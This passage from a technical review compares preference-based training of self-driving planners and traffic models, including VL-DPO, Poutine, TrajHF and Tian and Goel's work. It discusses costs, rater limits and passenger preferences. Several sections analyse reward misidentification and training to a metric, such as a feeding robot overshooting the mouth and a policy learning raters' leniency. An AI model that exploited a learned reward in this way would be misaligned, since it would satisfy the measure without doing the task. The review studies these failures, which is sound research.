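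Human pairs also gave the lower displacement error, so which method does better depends on the measure. The difference in RFS is 0.15 points over what appear to be 479 test scenes, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. If scores vary by about two points from scene to scene, each method's average is uncertain by about 0.09 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Comparing scores gives a more direct check on Gemini's judgment. Its chosen trajectories had an average RFS of 7.297, compared with 7.293 for the middle trajectory of the 12 and 7.228 for the one to which the pretrained model gave the highest probability. By this measure, Gemini's reasoning about objects and risks did no better than picking the middle trajectory. Its choices were clearly closer to the top-rated path than the most likely trajectory was (2.95 metres against 3.19), and RFS ignores small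 differences inside its rectangles, so Gemini's choices may be more informative than the scores suggest. But the result doesn't establish that Gemini can replace human raters.

In another experiment, giving the planner a single label from Gemini, such as "left lane change" or "move to stop", raised RFS to 8.06 without any pairs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from Gemini's choice of maneuver for the scene rather than from the comparisons themselves. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues still prefer the pairs because the label would require running Gemini while the car drives.

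### Which scenes carried ratings

The public version of WOD-E2E has 2,037 training segments, 479 validation segments and 1,505 test segments. Xu and colleagues released human ratings only for the validation segments and kept the test ratings to score entries in Waymo's 2025 challenge. An outside developer therefore has ratings for 1,437 paths across 479 scenes.

This is hard to reconcile with VL-DPO, which trains on the top-rated path in each example and reports scores on held-out ratings. The paper describes every example in the dataset as having three rated paths but doesn't explain where the training ratings came from. They most likely came from an unreleased set at Waymo, since the researchers also used the company's internal software to add map and traffic data. The researchers could instead have split the validation scenes between training and testing, but the paper doesn't describe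 such a split.

Training on Gemini's pairs alone needs no human ratings, but it gained only 0.15 points. The variants with large gains all copied top-rated paths. Outsiders who want to repeat the work have such paths for at most 479 scenes, and they would have to set some of those scenes aside for testing.

### Poutine and the problem of training for the score

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to train Poutine, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning and then a list of waypoints. After imitation learning, they refined it with group relative policy optimization, using RFS as the reward, so training favored trajectories that matched highly rated paths. The public ratings cover only the validation segments, so an outside team would have had to use those segments for the reward.

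Poutine reached an RFS of 7.986 on Waymo's test set, the highest on the leaderboard as of August 2025. Xu and colleagues compare it with two similar models:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes, rewarded for low displacement error | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | None | 7.736 |
| Poutine | Yes, rewarded for high RFS | 7.986 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the final measure. This is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because the three models also learned from different datasets and different written explanations. The scores also aren't comparable with VL-DPO's, because VL-DPO started from Waymo's internal data and receives a finished description of the scene.

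A larger problem is that developers trained both Poutine and VL-DPO to match paths that human raters scored highly, then used RFS to measure how well the policies matched other paths rated under the same instructions. A high RFS shows that a policy has learned what Waymo's raters reward. If those raters are too lenient about close passes, the policy can learn to pass closely, and its RFS will go up. New raters with different instructions could reveal this fault by comparing the policy's plans from before and after training.

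The published results for both models are also open-loop, so training on ratings could have improved the five-second predictions without making the car better at recovering when it drifts.

### Preferences taken from demonstrations and rules

Tian and Goel used software instead of people to rank their model's outputs. The model simulates traffic with up to 128 road users, and they wanted it to behave more like real traffic. For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 versions of what might happen next. The software ranked these by similarity to the recording, and Tian and Goel treated the 16 closest as preferred and the 16 furthest as rejected in training.

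Similarity here doesn't mean distance in metres. The software compares collisions, distance to the edge of the road, clearance, effort of steering and braking, and speed, with collisions weighted most heavily. It matches moments in the simulation to moments in the recording at the lowest total cost, so a car that makes the right maneuver slightly late still counts as similar. The researchers compared several ways of using the recordings, scored by Waymo's measure of realism:

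| Training | Realism |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.721 |
| Pairs ranked by displacement error | 0.714 |
| Pairs that treat the recording as preferred and every simulation as rejected | 0.720 |
| Imitation of the most similar simulations | 0.723 |
| Pairs ranked by similarity of features | 0.739 |

The gains are small. Imitating the good simulations barely helped, because it also made the bad ones more likely. Training on pairs ranked by displacement error made performance worse, so how the pairs are ranked matters as much as having them.

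The method in the third row failed for a different reason. When Tian and Goel trained a network to tell recordings from simulations, it relied mainly on how smooth the movement was. It gave a simulation with realistic but slightly jagged movement a 19 percent chance of being preferred, and a smooth one in which cars behaved unnaturally an 88 percent chance. This resembles causal confusion, because smoothness was correlated with human driving in the data but wasn't what made the driving good.

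Tian and Goel also found that training on a small set of preferences could make the model worse than training on none. With about half a preference pair per training example, the model moved away from its pretrained behavior and became less realistic. Adding more pairs reversed this. Because the model was a small traffic model, the result doesn't show how many pairs a planner would need, but it suggests that training a planner on only a few hundred human ratings might make it worse.

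*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), presents a method called TrajHF that comes partly from Li Auto. Despite the title, its reward contains no comparisons. The developers gather recordings of human driving in a particular style, such as aggressive driving. The policy then generates several trajectories for each recorded situation, and its reward is

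R = −(a × average distance from the human path + b × distance at the end of the path)

where a and b are fixed weights. A trajectory that ends half a metre from the aggressive driver's position gets a higher reward than one that ends two metres away. This is imitation of a chosen group of drivers, carried out by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues add an ordinary cloning loss so that the policy doesn't lose its general driving ability. Human judgment affects the result through the choice of recordings, but nobody has to say which of two generated trajectories is better.

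DriveDPO uses rules to make its pairs. Its developers wanted to stop a policy from producing paths that look human but are unsafe, so they used rule-based safety scores to decide which paths to reject. TakeAD takes its preferences from the driving program that takes over in simulation. The words "preference" and "human feedback" therefore cover very different sources:

| Method | What it trains | Who or what makes the preference | Form of the signal |
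|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Reward for a simulated car | People | Choices between two drives |
| TrafficRLHF | Simulated traffic | People | Preferences about realism |
| Poutine | Driving policy | People, through Waymo's ratings | RFS as a reward |
| VL-DPO, human-pair version | Driving model | People, through Waymo's ratings | Top-rated path to copy, and three pairs per scene |
| VL-DPO, main version | Driving model | Gemini for the pairs, people for the path to copy | Top-rated path to copy, and 11 pairs per scene |
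| DriveCritic | Judge of trajectories | GPT-5, or an assumption that the human path is better | Pairs |
| DriveJudge | Judge of trajectories | People, plus DriveCritic's labels | Reasonable or not, then pairs |
| DriveDPO | Driving policy | Safety rules | Pairs |
| TakeAD | Driving policy | A rule-based driving program | Pairs |
| Tian and Goel | Simulated traffic | Closeness to a recording | 16 pairs per scene |
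| TrajHF | Driving policy | Closeness to a human path in the desired style | Numerical reward |

Of the methods in the table that train a planner for the car itself, only Poutine and VL-DPO use people's judgments of candidate trajectories. Both rely on Waymo's ratings, for which people scored three trajectories at a time instead of choosing between two.

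## Why developers rarely ask people to compare driving clips

Published methods for training driving policies seldom use people's comparisons of candidate trajectories. In their 2026 survey of post-training, Yang and colleagues describe six methods that train a policy on preferences, and don't mention human raters comparing trajectories for any of them. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses software to judge the paths. The method keeps the quarter of a planner's candidate paths that lie closest to the human driver's path and sorts them into three groups by reward. Training then favors the desirable paths over the undesirable ones.

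*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) is another exception, besides Poutine and VL-DPO. It describes a reward model that learns from people's judgments of which of two drives was more ethical. Companies may also collect comparisons without publishing them. Waymo, for example, appears to hold more human ratings than it has released.

Researchers who explain why they avoid human judgments mostly cite cost. Tian and Goel call preference rankings costly and slow to collect, especially when a rater has to follow many road users at once. *LaViPlan* (2025) cites the labor and computing that human feedback requires, and adds that a learned reward model may be exploitable. Song and colleagues criticize Waymo's ratings as expensive to scale. None of these research papers explains what a carmaker does in its production software. Other explanations, such as the difficulty of judging a path that nobody drove,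 are inferences from how driving data and comparisons work.

### An hour of driving and an hour of rating

An hour of driving yields 720 non-overlapping five-second futures, or 14,400 positions at 20 per future. A rater who ranks three paths picks one of six orders, which conveys at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If each position is two 10-bit numbers, a single recorded future takes up 400 bits, about 150 times as many as the ranking conveys.

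This ratio greatly overstates the difference, because most of the recorded positions are predictable. Suppose that in 95 percent of five-second stretches the driver simply carries on, and in the other 5 percent brakes or changes lanes. Learning which of the two happened then conveys only 0.29 bits on average:

−0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

A rater who spends five seconds on each pair of paths also makes 720 judgments an hour. Each one conveys up to one bit if the two paths seemed equally likely to be better beforehand:

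| Source | Judgments per hour | Bits per judgment | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving, carry on or not | 720 | 0.29 | about 206 |
| Pairs, rater always right | 720 | 1 | 720 |
| Pairs, rater wrong 5 percent of the time | 720 | 0.71 | about 514 |

The first row leaves out finer details, such as exactly how fast the driver went. Even so, a policy could learn more about which maneuver to choose from an hour of careful rating than from an hour of uneventful driving. Recordings are cheaper, though, because raters have to be paid, while the drivers were making the trip anyway.

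How much the wage matters depends on how many comparisons a planner needs. Tian and Goel estimated 633 days of rating for simulations of whole traffic scenes. A rater judging one car's plan has less to follow but still has to look at the surrounding traffic, so their figure of 4.9 seconds for a scene with ten road users is a reasonable guide. At that speed, one person would need 136 hours, or 17 working days, to compare 100,000 pairs. At 42.1 seconds, their figure for eighty road users, the same pairs would take about 1,170 hours. A company that runs a fleet of test cars could afford the wages in either case.

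Labeling time becomes a serious problem if the number of comparisons has to grow with the training set. One pair for each of the 59.8 million segments in Waymo's scaling study would take about 81,000 hours at 4.9 seconds each, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Tian and Goel's small traffic model got worse when they trained it on too few preferences. Comparisons also go out of date, because once training has changed the policy, the old pairs may not contain the mistakes it now makes.

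### Getting more from each answer

Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them well. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested ways of pairing items for human judgment, without reference to driving. When only a small number of comparisons was available, choosing pairs at random wasted many of them. Their best method pairs items with similar results so far, as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players, and also favors pairs whose outcome should be most informative.

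Raters can also say why they prefer a path. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, call comparisons easier to give than demonstrations but "far less informative". So after each choice in their driving simulator, people also pick the feature that made the most difference. They have seven options, including speed, distance to other cars and distance from the lane center. If a person prefers the slower of two paths because it stays further from a truck, this second answer prevents the software from learning a preference for slow driving.

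In simulated tests with up to 40 questions, this method found the right weights faster than comparisons alone. In a pilot study with a few people, choices also became more consistent. The researchers measured consistency with β, a constant that multiplies the difference in reward in the choice model. They estimated β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 with the extra question. If path A's reward is half a point higher than path B's, a person would pick A 69 percent of the time with the lower value and 94 percent with the higher one. Part of this improvement may come from the choice of pairs, because the method picks paths that differ in only a few features and are easier to compare. In a later laboratory study, participants preferred the car that had learned from the richer questions.

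These savings weaken the cost argument against comparisons. But the method needs a short list of features that people can name, which a planner that works from camera images doesn't have.

### Judging what people can already do

Comparisons are most useful when people can recognize good behavior but can't demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed their method for such tasks. It runs these steps at the same time:

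1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a separate network predicts.
2. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the policy's behavior. Several versions of the reward network predict which clip in each pair a person will prefer, and the software selects the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them.
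4. The reward network trains on all the answers collected so far.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from human comparisons. A backflip is hard to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer. Training took 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot trained on it managed a much less elegant backflip.

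Later tools made the judging faster. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has people compare groups of clips, so one decision produces several preferences. Its robot learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes, about two seconds each.

Preference labels became popular partly because they cost less than expert demonstrations, according to *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In driving, demonstrations cost less because most adults can drive and a fleet records them doing it. A developer can usually find a good left turn in the logs for less than it costs to have a rater compare two generated turns.

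Christiano and colleagues taught a policy to drive with the flow of traffic in a video game from about an hour of feedback, so comparisons can teach a driving behavior. But they chose that behavior because its reward was hard to write, and a person could presumably have demonstrated it by playing the game.

Ordinary drivers can't demonstrate everything, however. Few can control a skid on ice, and no developer wants them to practice among other cars. Raters could compare two simulated responses to the same skid, but these are harder to judge than a backflip, whose failure is obvious in a two-second clip. The choice between braking and steering on ice depends on how much grip the tires have, which a clip doesn't show. For such emergencies, the developer may need expert raters or a good physical simulation, which can measure whether the car stopped in time without a rater.

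### Paths that nobody drove

A recorded human drive shows how other road users responded to what the driver did, but a rater judging a different path from the same moment has no recording of how they would have responded to it.

Suppose a driver waits for a van to pass and then merges behind it. One of the candidate paths merges in front of the van instead. In the recording, the van keeps its speed, because nobody pulled out in front of it. If the rater takes the recording literally, the van hits the car from behind. If the rater assumes the van's driver would have braked, the merge might look efficient or a little rude. Two raters with the same driving preferences could therefore disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the van's driver would have braked.

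Looking ahead in the recording, as Waymo's raters do, works well for hazards that don't react to the car, such as a fallen ladder or a closed lane. It works badly for merging and for taking turns at an intersection, where whether the maneuver was good depends on how the other driver responds.

Rule-based scores have the same weakness when they replay recorded traffic, so it isn't a reason to prefer rules over human raters. A rater at least knows that van drivers usually brake for a merging car, even though a replayed van can't react. Developers can also have simulated road users respond to each candidate trajectory and show the rater the result, but Song and colleagues note that interactive simulation is expensive and differs from real roads. If the simulated van always gives way, for example, raters will approve merges that would be dangerous in front of a real one.

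### Clips that rules can already sort

People would waste their time comparing a path that hits a parked car with one that doesn't, because software can find the collision. To see where rules and people part ways, Song and colleagues applied NAVSIM's extended rules to human driving, where 1 is a perfect score. These are averages over the test scenes:

| Check | Human drivers' average score |
|---|---|
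| No at-fault collision | 1.00 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 1.00 |
| Drives in the right direction | 1.00 |
| Keeps enough time to avoid a collision | 1.00 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.97 |
| Extended comfort | 0.90 |
| Keeps to its lane | 0.87 |
| Makes progress | 0.87 |

The high scores for safety mean that the rules rarely flag competent driving as unsafe. They don't show that the rules catch every dangerous plan, since the trained drivers in these recordings produced few dangerous situations. Human judgment seems to add the most on lane keeping, progress and comfort, where good drivers often break the rules.

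Differences in these qualities are often small, which makes the comparisons uninformative. If one path is a tenth of a point better than the other, the choice model gives it a 52.5 percent chance of being picked. A developer would need about 1,100 independent answers for a 95 percent chance that the majority picks the better path. Two clips of a car following its lane, one ten centimetres further left, could easily differ this little. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that training on pairs may bring little improvement if the paths don't show a meaningful trade-off.

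A developer can select pairs that are easier to judge. For their progress-only comparisons, Song and colleagues required the alternative path to score at least 0.2 higher on progress than the human path, and they discarded pairs that were still too ambiguous. This makes each answer more useful, but it adds work before the rating starts. It also removes some of the close decisions that no rule covers, which were a reason to ask people.

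### Whether comparisons repair what cloning gets wrong

Comparing planned paths from recorded scenes does little to reduce covariate shift. Each scene starts with the car where an experienced driver or an earlier system put it, and the rater sees only the next few seconds. If the policy tends to drift toward the edge of the road after half a minute, the rater won't see the drift in these comparisons.

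However, this limit comes from using recorded scenes, and comparisons don't have to use them. Christiano and colleagues took every clip from the policy's own behavior, so people judged the situations that its mistakes led to. They found that collecting these judgments during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A driving developer could do the same in closed-loop simulation, provided the simulated cars react realistically.

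A reward model can also learn the wrong cue, just as a cloned policy can. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with three simulated robot arms. Software with access to the true reward made 52,326 comparisons for each task, and a network learned to predict them. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

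| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but policies trained on those rewards did badly. In nearly all the feeding task's examples, the spoon approached from in front of the person's face. The reward network learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always better, so the robot tried to carry it past the mouth and behind the head. No comparison had included such a movement, so the network had no data showing that it was bad.

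The same thing could happen in driving. If the rejected clips in a dataset are mostly too fast, a reward model may learn that slower is always better. It would correctly predict new comparisons of the same kind, but a policy trained on it might crawl along an empty road.

When Tien and colleagues simulated people who choose somewhat inconsistently, the policies got worse even though accuracy on new comparisons, the usual test, stayed high. The feeding robot also did badly when the reward network's input left out the food particles. It succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when they were included. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A driving reward model that receives only lanes and vehicle positions would have a similar problem if its raters had judged from video. They might reject a path because of a puddle that isn't in the model's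 input, and training would then link their choice to something else.

Tien and colleagues used no human judgments and no driving tasks, so the size of the effect may not be the same for human comparisons of driving. Their 52,326 comparisons are exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the network may have seen only a few hundred different movements. They expect that collecting new comparisons as the policy changes could help, although they tested this only briefly. A penalty for departing from the training data made performance worse.

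Handwritten rules can fail too, as the puddle example showed, but an engineer who finds that a rule ignores water can read the rule and add a term. A false cue in a reward network is harder to find, and high accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal it.

### Rare scenes and comfort

The argument that fleets already supply enough driving data is weakest for rare events. Waymo's search for difficult scenes kept about one mile in 3,100. At 30 miles per hour, that is more than 100 hours of driving for every two minutes of useful data, and each scene shows only one response. When a flock of birds lands on the road, braking gently and steering around it might both be reasonable. A few minutes of rating can add judgments about paths the driver didn't take, which is little time compared with the driving needed to find the scene. The published gains from Waymo's ratings come from scenes like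 these.

Comparisons may also suit ethical choices, because developers can't deliberately collect demonstrations of them. The raters' answers would then serve as a standard of conduct, so it would matter a great deal who the raters are and how often they disagree.

Video clips are a poor way to ask people about comfort. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their comparisons because it is subjective and hard to judge by eye. Passengers feel braking and turning, so a developer would learn more by having people ride in the car.

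### How people want to be driven

Fleet recordings show how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. They first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers didn't tell participants that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make that style harder to recognize.

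Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). On each task, 80 to 93 percent chose the style they believed was theirs. But 46 to 67 percent misidentified their own style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

A valid objection to cloning is that people may want a car that drives more cautiously than they do. If so, even a perfect copy of their driving would disappoint them, and more recordings wouldn't help.

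The evidence is thin, though. Six of the 15 participants never preferred another style to their own. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others people on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than theirs. The statistical test appears to treat each person's answers on different tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator had no motion, and participants could choose only among the styles offered. They also rated each ride on a scale, so the study supports asking passengers what they want but doesn't show that pairwise comparisons are the best way to ask.

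In another simulator study, *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues report that the preferred style also depends on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car. Asking buyers once, at the time of purchase, to choose between "cautious" and "assertive" would miss this variation.

Developers can offer different driving styles without training on comparisons. TrajHF copies drivers who already have the desired style. *Drive As You Like* (2025) starts from one cloned planner, gives it several output branches, and trains each with a reward for a different style. People then only have to choose among finished styles, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a planner. With four styles, a passenger could find a favorite in three comparisons, or in twelve if they have to choose separately for highways,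 city streets, intersections and parking.
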